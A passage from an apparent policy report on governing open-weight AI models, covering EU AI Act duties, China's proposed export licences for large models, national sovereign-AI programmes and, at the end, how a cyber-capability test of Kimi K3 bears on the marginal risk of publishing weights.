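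DeepSeek does not need a representative in the EU for a model released under an MIT licence and trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek would still have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but the Commission would have no representative in the EU to ask for them.

The Commission could fine a Chinese developer that ignored the rules, but it might struggle to collect if the company had no assets in Europe. An order to withdraw the model could remove the official download page but not existing copies. The developer could also exclude the EU in its licence, as Meta did with the image-reading versions of Llama 4. A European company that then built the model into a product for the EU market would become the provider and take on the provider's duties, although it might know very little about the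 training data.

Testing, by contrast, is easier with open weights. The EU's Joint Research Centre evaluates Chinese models on its own machines without asking the developers for special access, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has begun similar experiments, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The Commission had to negotiate for access to closed models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos, though that was before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

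### Support for European open models

The Commission also funds open models, while France and other member states pursue their own sovereign AI plans. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, is building open models for the EU's languages with a budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products.

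These measures are small compared with what frontier developers spend, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has proposed that Europe not try to win the race to build frontier models. Users who want the best open model therefore often look to China. LB.ua reported in October that a leading German technology company was dropping Mistral for Chinese open models. Purchasing rules could give European developers steadier customers, but agencies would have to accept weaker models for a while.

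### Too narrow and too wide

Open-source groups welcomed the exemption, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that it is not a "blank cheque". Developers who find it too narrow can point out that it ends just where open models become most useful, and that a fixed threshold excludes more models as training budgets grow. Volunteer projects must also write a copyright policy without a legal department.

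The Commission can answer that a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in a free model. It can also raise the threshold through a delegated act (secondary legislation), and providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission's case for applying the copyright duties to small projects is weaker. Authors have a fair claim to know whether a developer used their work, but a volunteer group has much the same duties as a company that can easily pay for advice.

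By contrast, the French consultancy inno3 objects that a model can count as open source without its training data. It also fears "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use. The guidelines address much of the concern about open washing, since the licence of Llama, one of inno3's examples, doesn't qualify. Its other example, Mistral 7B-Instruct, is a poor one because it has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The objection about training data still stands, because a summary of the training content isn't enough to rebuild the model.

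The Centre for Future Generations warned of a two-tier system in which regulators examine closed models rigorously and equally capable open ones hardly at all. In principle, the Act prevents this by applying the same duties to every model with systemic risk. But a capable model trained with little compute, such as gpt-oss-120b, can stay below the threshold and be subject only to the lighter duties.

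The Commission replies that it can designate a small but unusually capable model as posing systemic risk. This works reasonably well for closed models, because the provider can still add safeguards after the decision, but it may come too late for open weights. Providers must notify the Commission about large training runs in advance, but it may first hear of a small, capable model on the day anyone can download it.

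## China: from promoting open models to licensing the export of the largest

The European Commission can ask Moonshot for documents, but the Chinese government can decide whether the company may publish its weights. For years the Chinese government encouraged developers to publish model weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the largest and most capable Chinese models, with a fast procedure for open releases.

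### Why Beijing favoured open release

The Chinese government wants people to use AI widely, and free models help with that. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The plan also supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which cheap open models spread through factories and logistics networks, and data from their use improves the models. The paper was written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so the government subsidises access to models and sometimes buys licences outright.

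Open release also helps Chinese developers cope with limits on chips. Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, though another estimate for China was $98 billion. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When developers publish their designs, competitors can adopt what works without repeating the experiments. Developers also avoid the cost of serving users who run the models on their own machines.

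The third benefit is influence abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies, which trailed the American leaders, gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust and worldwide use. Foreign developers who build on Qwen also get used to Chinese tools and technical standards.

It is less clear how far the government planned this. China's national AI plan of 2017 already listed openness and open source among its principles. But according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the success of DeepSeek-R1 apparently surprised China's leaders. The AI Plus plan came seven months after the model's release. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. The companies probably chose open release largely for their own reasons, and the government then supported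 a choice that suited it.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to models built on it, and that open release makes it easier for criminals to train harmful models. The framework is guidance, so it does not require developers to keep any weights private.

### Duties of a service and of a publisher

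China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. A provider must obtain its training data lawfully and keep the model's output within the state's content rules. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the cyberspace regulator. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

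The measures don't apply to companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They don't mention published weights, but the most natural reading is that someone who uploads a model without running a service is not a provider, while a company that builds a public chatbot on that model is.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba both publish weights and run public services, so the content rules for those services also shape the weights. Under a technical standard of February 2024, providers that build on another company's foundation model should use one already on file with the regulator. A developer that only publishes weights therefore had a commercial reason to file its model, even if no rule required it, because Chinese businesses would otherwise hesitate to build public services on it.

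These duties mostly concern what a service shows to people in China. They did not require a review of weights before publication and had little to do with what foreigners download.

### The draft catalogue of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. In questions and answers published the same day, the Ministry of Commerce grouped the AI technologies under large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), computing clusters and information processing.

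The ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N). The proposed bans cover AI-assisted network attacks, the automatic generation and mutation of malicious code, and agents for particularly sensitive settings such as defence. The licensed group includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers need. It also includes design technology for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

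The most important entry for open weights covers the core technology of large models: the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture design, and methods for making training and use more efficient. Press accounts differ on the conditions a model must meet to be covered. The Straits Times reported that a model must have been trained on "important data" and also have either at least two trillion parameters or a world top-ten ranking. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* gives size and leading capability as alternatives and treats sensitive data separately.

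JT&N worked from the annex to the announcement, and its account supports KSL's reading. A model needs a licence if it meets any one of the thresholds for computing, parameters or ranking. ChinaTalk, which also studied the draft, reached the same conclusion. "Important data" belongs to a different entry, and a third entry bans the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law.

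| Condition | Treatment under the draft | Which models meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence | No released Chinese model by 20 October, on ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch AI's estimates |
| At least two trillion parameters | Licence | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| A place in the world's top ten | Licence | Depends on which rankings officials accept |
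| Training on important data | Licence, with exceptions | Outsiders usually can't tell |
| Training on core data | Ban | Outsiders usually can't tell |

The compute threshold is the same as California's, but it would miss the models that matter most in China. One of the four models above two trillion parameters is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Luong gives for the earlier Qwen3-Max, the formula for training compute gives:

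6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a fifth of the compute threshold, although the model is well above the parameter threshold. Counting all the parameters therefore suits a country whose developers build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Developers could respond by keeping their models just under two trillion parameters. This would be a real sacrifice for Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion.

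The ranking test is much vaguer. According to ChinaTalk, it counts rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign evaluators and by large industrial platforms. These rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft names no official ranking, so a cheap and popular model could qualify through heavy use even if it was far from the most capable. But the test doesn't go out of date as models improve, as a fixed number does.

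The test is also hard to apply to open releases, because a model usually enters a ranking only after people can use it. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, they are public before anyone has ranked the model. If the developer sells access first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the model might reach the top ten while the weights are still private, and the developer would then need a licence to publish them.

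China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The entry on important data has two exceptions. It doesn't cover a model if the important data was lawfully available to the public. It also doesn't cover a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided that the important data didn't substantially improve research on core technology in its field, the developer took security measures and the model doesn't reproduce the data. If officials measure the share in tokens, the limit for a model trained on 36 trillion tokens would be 36 billion. The exceptions apply only to this entry, so a model that qualifies for one can still need a licence because of its size.

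### What stays outside, and how the fast licence would work

The ministry considers technology exported when it moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an API receives answers but not the restricted technology, so the controls do not cover online services. The US government took the opposite position in June, when it treated foreigners' remote use of Anthropic's models as an export.

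| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Through a new open release | Automatic licence |
| From the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | An export, but with an automatic licence |
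| By receiving private weights to run independently | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

The ministry hasn't precisely defined "lightweight version". JT&N warns companies against relying on the label, since a compressed model on a phone and the full weights on a customer's server may get different treatment.

Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* describes two steps for obtaining an ordinary licence. Before signing a contract, the exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, which reviews the technology together with the science authorities and may issue a letter of intent. After signing, the exporter applies for the licence. This procedure doesn't suit an open release, which often involves no contract.

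The ministry therefore promises automatic licences for open releases, which would let a company export essentially as soon as it reports the export. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* presents this as support for open-source development. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to making chips abroad. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, would get further help.

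The ministry's statement doesn't define open source, so it is unclear whether a model like Kimi K3, whose terms restrict large hosts, would qualify for an automatic licence. An automatic licence presumably wouldn't permit the export of a banned technology, and it is unclear whether the ban covers a general model that is very good at writing malicious code or only tools made for that purpose. Developers would still need a licence to export unpublished training methods, because publishing a model's weights makes only the weights public.

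The exclusion for public material lets foreign users keep the Chinese models they have, but new models may reach them more slowly. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warns that compliance work could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A cloud company can download the weights once they are public, but one that wants them before launch day, or wants private software to run them faster, would be receiving technology that isn't public yet.

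### Registration since 16 October

Most of the draft has no legal force yet, but its registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what companies must report, including the recipient, the destination, and the technology's use and expected value. Registration covers transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreign entity, and the ministry can add other cases.

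ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the government required registration during the consultation. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Registration lets officials see what companies plan to release before the release becomes irreversible, and how many releases a final rule would affect.

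The first reported cases went smoothly. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state broadcaster's social media post of 22 October, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within six days of the announcement. This suggests registration can be quick, but the broadcaster had good reason to publicise easy cases, and a company that met delays might prefer not to say so.

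### What the companies advised

Officials had been discussing restrictions with the industry for months. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. China's economic planning agency also took part. Two people familiar with the talks said they covered limits on the most advanced models, including open ones. One said officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

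None of the three companies commented, and nobody has reported what they asked for. The ministry says only that it "fully" heard the views of major companies before publishing the draft. There is no public file of comments like the one NTIA published in 2024.

The draft looks like something the companies could accept. It leaves their online services alone, gives open releases automatic licences, and makes it easier to run data centres and have chips made abroad. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed stricter rules: simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a bar on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models. The October draft doesn't impose such a bar on models just because they are large.

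This is weak evidence that companies talked officials out of stricter limits. The July report shows only that officials discussed limits on open models. The State Council's policy had also favoured open release long before the meetings, so the ministry had its own reasons to be lenient.

### What developers have released since

Alibaba then introduced a new version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson reported this in mid-November in an article about Chinese companies limiting their models' ability to help with cyberattacks, but they gave no explanation from Alibaba. The draft may have contributed to the decision, but we can't conclude that from this release. Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025, and because it also sells cloud computing, it earns more from a flagship model if competing cloud providers can't offer it.

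By contrast, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. The model is a further-trained Kimi K3, so it should also be well over the proposed parameter threshold, and Moonshot presumably had to register the release. ChinaTalk had pointed out that companies had an incentive to publish large models before the rule became final, since weights that were already public would stay outside it. The government didn't stop the release, even though it is the kind the draft covers.

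Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connected these changes to the proposed export ban on attack tools, but the timing makes it doubtful that the draft ban was the main cause. Moonshot would normally have had to decide what to leave out of its training data before training began, probably before 16 October. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. The companies may have known what was coming from their talks with officials, or they may have been worried about misuse themselves. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm in cyberattacks and later in biology.

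### A closing door or a power in reserve

The consultation ended on 15 November. No final catalogue had appeared in public reports by early December, so the registration duty presumably still applied. The ministries may take a while, since they proposed adding battery cathode technology to the catalogue in January 2025 and didn't finish until July.

The draft may mean that China is starting to close its open models. That would fit a pattern Singer and Sheehan describe, in which the Chinese leadership loosens its control of technology companies when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Chinese models have come much closer to the leading American ones since 2025, and in July officials discussed limits on open models. But Singer and Sheehan also noted that a weak economy was pushing policy the other way, towards growth, which made Beijing's next moves harder to predict.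 Free models still help the economy in the way the AI Plus plan intended.

The other reading, which Thorbecke shares, is that Beijing has created a power it doesn't mean to use much for now. This fits the text better. Like the American Diffusion Rule, the draft is oddly stricter about private sales than about publication. A company could publish the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model with an automatic licence, but would have to apply for an ordinary licence to sell the same weights privately to one foreign customer. This makes sense if officials mainly want to know about releases in advance and to be able to stop one.

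The catalogue's history also supports this reading. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the list. The wording was broad enough to cover algorithms that many internet companies use, but the rule hardly affected most companies other than TikTok. The Mondaq guide reports that few companies had applied for a licence and had their cases formally accepted for review. It adds that a company's prominence and the international situation may influence a review as much as the technology does.

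A licence for open weights could work the same way. Officials could withdraw the automatic licence or take longer to process a particular release. Their leverage over foreign users would come from being able to withhold the next model. Dropping the automatic licence from the final text, or stalling a large model's release after its developer registers, would be good evidence that China is closing its models. A company's quiet decision not to publish would be much harder to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it feared a refusal or just wanted to sell access.

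## Other countries: open models as a route to independence

Most countries have no leading AI developer, so they depend on what the US and Chinese governments let companies supply. They can rent closed models, which are nearly all American, or download open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Access to both looked less certain in 2026. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June after a US government directive, and in October China proposed export licences for its largest models. CNAS (2026) introduced *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, its October paper on the implications for AI sovereignty, by describing the proposal as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights.

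The June interruption weakened Washington's case for buying American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) listed erratic export controls among the obstacles to selling it abroad. That same week, the State Department was expanding Pax Silica, its project to build an American-led supply chain in chips and AI. China was offering an alternative. On 16 July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and a day later Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warned that an institution that can distribute a resource can also limit access to it.

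Many governments now fund their own AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Open weights appeal to these governments because, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, they break the dependency that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight".

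### South Korea

South Korea has gone further than most of these countries in both law and spending. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Under the decree, a system counts as high-performance AI if its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator of such a system may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000.

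The Act has no exemption for open weights, but Korea's own models are far below the threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1 uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a fiftieth of the threshold, so the safety duties would apply to only the largest foreign models, if any. The decree covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, so a foreign company that uploads a very large model might fall under it. It is less clear who is responsible once a Korean company builds on that model. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found that the Act gives little detail on how duties are divided among companies in the supply chain.

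The American trade group CCIA (2025) advised the science ministry on the draft decree, objecting mainly to the transparency duties, the method for identifying high-impact systems and the impact assessments. It did not list open weights among its main concerns, perhaps because the draft did little to threaten them.

Most of the argument in Korea has been about the money. The science ministry runs a contest to build a model that ranks in the world's top ten, uses domestic technology and can serve public institutions. The contest started with five teams, and the ministry planned to drop one in January 2026. Then it emerged that Naver Cloud had used open-source technology from Alibaba. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) reports similar complaints that Upstage's model resembled one from Zhipu and SK Telecom's configuration resembled DeepSeek's. The ministry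 dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and announced an extra round to fill the gap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that neither wanted to try again.

Whether Naver's borrowing should have mattered depends on what Korea wants from the contest. Alibaba can't take back a component that Naver has already downloaded, so a model that included it would keep working in a crisis. But a company that borrows a component learns less about making one, and the contest is also meant to build that skill.

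The ministry cut the field again in August, eliminating Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined after the first round, despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It expects to choose two finalists from the remaining three in February 2027. A separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion) should start a month later, and Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, found it unclear how the two programmes would divide the work.

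The contest favours models that businesses can use freely. SK Telecom published A.X K1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and LG AI Research switched to the same licence for its 750-billion-parameter K-EXAONE 2.0. One of LG's smaller models already analyses more than 39,000 safety reports a day for the interior ministry, according to Herald Business' *LG AI Research unveils K-EXAONE 2.0 with 750 billion parameters*.

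### India and Japan

India has issued AI guidelines rather than a law like Korea's. The AI Governance Guidelines, which its IT ministry published in November 2025, rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and one of their principles is "innovation over restraint". They don't require anyone to test a model before publishing its weights. The committee that drafted them included a researcher from Microsoft's Indian laboratory, alongside officials, academics and lawyers. Microsoft therefore had some say in the drafting, but this doesn't show that the company shaped the text, since Indian ministers had been wary of a general AI law for some time.

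The public money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.1 billion according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The mission pays for shared computing and gave the start-up Sarvam access to several thousand Nvidia processors. Sarvam's first well-known reasoning model, released in May 2025, was a fine-tuned version of a small Mistral model. Sarvam then trained its own models, the largest with 105 billion parameters. It showed them at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 and published the weights. CNAS now counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country.

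This has not made Sarvam independent of foreign companies. In March 2026 it joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, whose members, including Mistral, pool data, research and computing to build open frontier models (Shivam). Sarvam gets access to resources that India can't easily provide, but it gets them from Nvidia, which already makes the chips it uses. Many Indian businesses also use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, so any delay in new Chinese releases would affect them.

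Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give guidance. The Act has no penalties and no special rule for open weights. It followed a report from the government's AI Strategy Council and a study group. The council's members included executives from Sony and from Sakura Internet, a cloud company that would profit if more Japanese firms ran models on rented domestic servers. The government publishes the list of members and summaries of the meetings.

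Japan also subsidises computing for model developers through a programme called GENIAC. Some of that money went into models based on Chinese ones. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model, and people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Another company in the programme, Abeja, used Qwen.

This can be a sensible way to spend public money. DeepSeek had already paid for the expensive part of the training, Rakuten could concentrate on Japanese, and DeepSeek can't withdraw V3. But a buyer worried about hidden flaws needs to know where a model came from, and shouldn't have to look in a configuration file to find out. The two governments also seem to differ on how much reuse they accept. Korea's ministry dropped a team amid complaints about a borrowed component, while Japan helped pay for a model that started from DeepSeek's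 weights.

### The United Kingdom and France

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but British companies may still publish weights as they like. The government relies mostly on its AI Security Institute, which has a large technical staff but no legal power to demand access to a model.

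This makes open weights unusually useful to British officials. The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, though usually only after release. It needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model, and the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 showed that a foreign government can interfere.

The UK government has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies, and has paid for new supercomputers. It hasn't reserved the money for open models. CNAS lists the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes in all three of computing, models and data.

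AI companies on both sides of the dispute over open weights have formal ties to the British government. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with it in 2025. Meta gave $1 million that year for a fellowship that places engineers in government to build tools with open models, including Llama. The sum is small, and the government promised nothing about regulation in return, but a department that depends on tools built with Llama has a practical reason to oppose restrictions on such models.

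France has no separate rule on publishing weights, because the EU AI Act covers this. It has supported open models with public money for longer than most countries. In 2022 an international group of researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer and published the weights. The state investment bank Bpifrance was an early investor in Mistral. Results have been uneven. The chatbot for Lucie, an openly documented French model that the state helped to fund, gave such absurd answers when it opened in January 2025 that the developers took it offline within days.

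Technology companies helped write France's AI strategy. A government commission that reported in March 2024 included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta and Joëlle Barral of Google. It called for about €5 billion a year in public spending for five years. Mistral stood to gain from this spending, and the members from Mistral and Meta had reason to want the government to favor open models.

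At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, most of it private and for data centres, including some from the United Arab Emirates. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, including open ones, with an initial $400 million from governments, charities and companies. About 60 countries signed a declaration in favour of "open" and "inclusive" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The declaration contained nothing precise about model weights, so the summit affected open models mainly through funding.

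### When a public body publishes the weights

In Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, public institutions train models and publish the weights themselves.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They licensed it under Apache 2.0 and published the training code and enough about the data for others to rebuild the model, so Apertus is open-source in the full sense. They left out the content of websites whose owners object to its use in training, even when the objection came after the pages had been collected, a restriction that a company competing for customers would be unlikely to accept.

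Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, began publishing its Falcon models in 2023. Its first licence for Falcon 40B required larger commercial users to pay a royalty, but the institute soon switched to Apache 2.0. It wrote a licence for the larger Falcon 180B that required companies to ask permission before offering the model as a service. Moonshot later set a similar condition for Kimi K3.

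MBZUAI, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, publishes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. It built the first version of K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen, and the second on a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch.

Neither country has a law on frontier models. The Emirates hardly need one to control these releases, because the government funds the developer and can decide to keep a model private.

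### What a stored copy gives a country

The canton of Ticino, in southern Switzerland, fine-tuned the open-weight model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Because the canton has its own copy of the weights, it can keep the documents on machines it controls, use the same version for as long as it likes, and train it again when the vocabulary changes.

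Running an open model on its own servers helps a government keep its documents confidential. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council's article pointed out that OpenAI could comply only because the conversations were on its servers. If Ticino sent its papers to an American chatbot, a foreign court could order the provider to hand them over.

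But none of this requires a Swiss model. Anyone can download Llama Scout too, and Ticino would have had the same privacy and protection against a cut-off with Meta's weights. The advantages of Apertus are that its training data is known and that Swiss taxpayers can fund its team in Zurich and Lausanne to make the next version.

The drawback is that Apertus performs well below the frontier. This matters little for translating a canton's letters but is a serious limitation for finding flaws in a power grid's software. Llama Scout, the model it was compared with, dates from April 2025 and is now easy to outperform.

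Most governments build on existing models instead of starting from scratch as the Swiss did. In spring 2026, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 23 of the 40 state-backed model projects that disclosed their approach built at least partly on an existing open-weight model. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's Gemma for its national model (Tony Blair Institute). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that most countries define sovereignty over a model as being able to run, modify and govern it at home, even if they didn't develop it alone. A downloaded copy of Gemma meets that standard. Chatham House says foreign open models serve middle powers much better than foreign closed ones, but that relying on them may still be a form of dependence.

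### What it still lacks

Chips are the most obvious gap. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and the Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion, consists of more than 4,000 Nvidia processors in a system that Oracle, another American company, operates. Chips a country already owns would keep working after an export ban, as downloaded weights would, but chips wear out and nobody can copy them.

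Keeping everything within the country can also make a service more fragile. In April, CNAS (2026) noted that Amazon's cloud normally keeps backups in other countries, but that the Emirates' rules on where data may be stored limited this. A government that wants its AI to keep working through a war or a power failure may be safer with a second copy abroad.

Another weakness is that these countries depend on others for newer versions, which companies as well as governments can withhold. Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose one. When Meta kept Muse Spark private, those projects kept what they already had, but they had no large successor to move to until Muse Spark Open arrived in October 2026. Meta kept the model private because its business plans changed, not because of an export control, and the governments that had built on Llama had no say in the decision.

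The ability to train a replacement model is the hardest to acquire. Judging by CNAS's figures, between a third and two-fifths of state-backed model projects now train from scratch, but most of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Even the larger ones took much less computing power to train than the leading Chinese models, which take less than the leading American ones.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
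| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (China), if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens | 95 billion | 36 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

SK Telecom trained A.X K1 in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia processors. At that rate, the same machines would need about ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for Korea's safety duties. Better methods would shorten this, and Korea's new frontier programme will presumably buy many more chips, but a country the size of Switzerland will probably remain short of that scale.

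A copy of the weights protects a country against suddenly losing access to a model, but does much less to keep it from falling behind. If Beijing stopped all new releases tomorrow, the Japanese companies that use Rakuten's model would notice nothing at first, but within a year or two their competitors elsewhere would have better models. That is why the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with another. Lawfare reports that officials in Malaysia call such models "something you can control", though this is true only of the version they already have.

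A cheaper precaution is to be ready to change suppliers. Singapore built earlier versions of its Sea-Lion models on Llama and Gemma, and its flagship now uses Qwen. If China restricted Qwen, Singapore could return to an American base model or try a French one, because it has its own collection of texts in the region's languages and can repeat the fine-tuning. The new version might be weaker, but it would take only months to build and wouldn't require a national supercomputer. Few governments are preparing for this. Only 9 per cent of the projects in CNAS's index, and 5 per cent of those launched in the first half of 2026, build national datasets or ways to share data.

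## Whether open weights add danger, and what testing can show

An attacker who downloads a model can keep it permanently, just as the canton of Ticino can. How much danger this adds depends on whether publishing the weights helps attackers more than defenders, and on whether the model's safeguards still work once anyone can alter it.

### Compared with what?

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on what attackers would have used without the new model, and a test of Kimi K3 shows how much that baseline matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, describes a test in which models attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average.

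| What the attacker would otherwise use | Average steps without Kimi K3 | What Kimi K3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best closed American models, safeguards off | 28.5 | Nothing |
| The same models as the public gets them | Not measured | Anything from nothing to 17 steps, depending on how well the safeguards hold |
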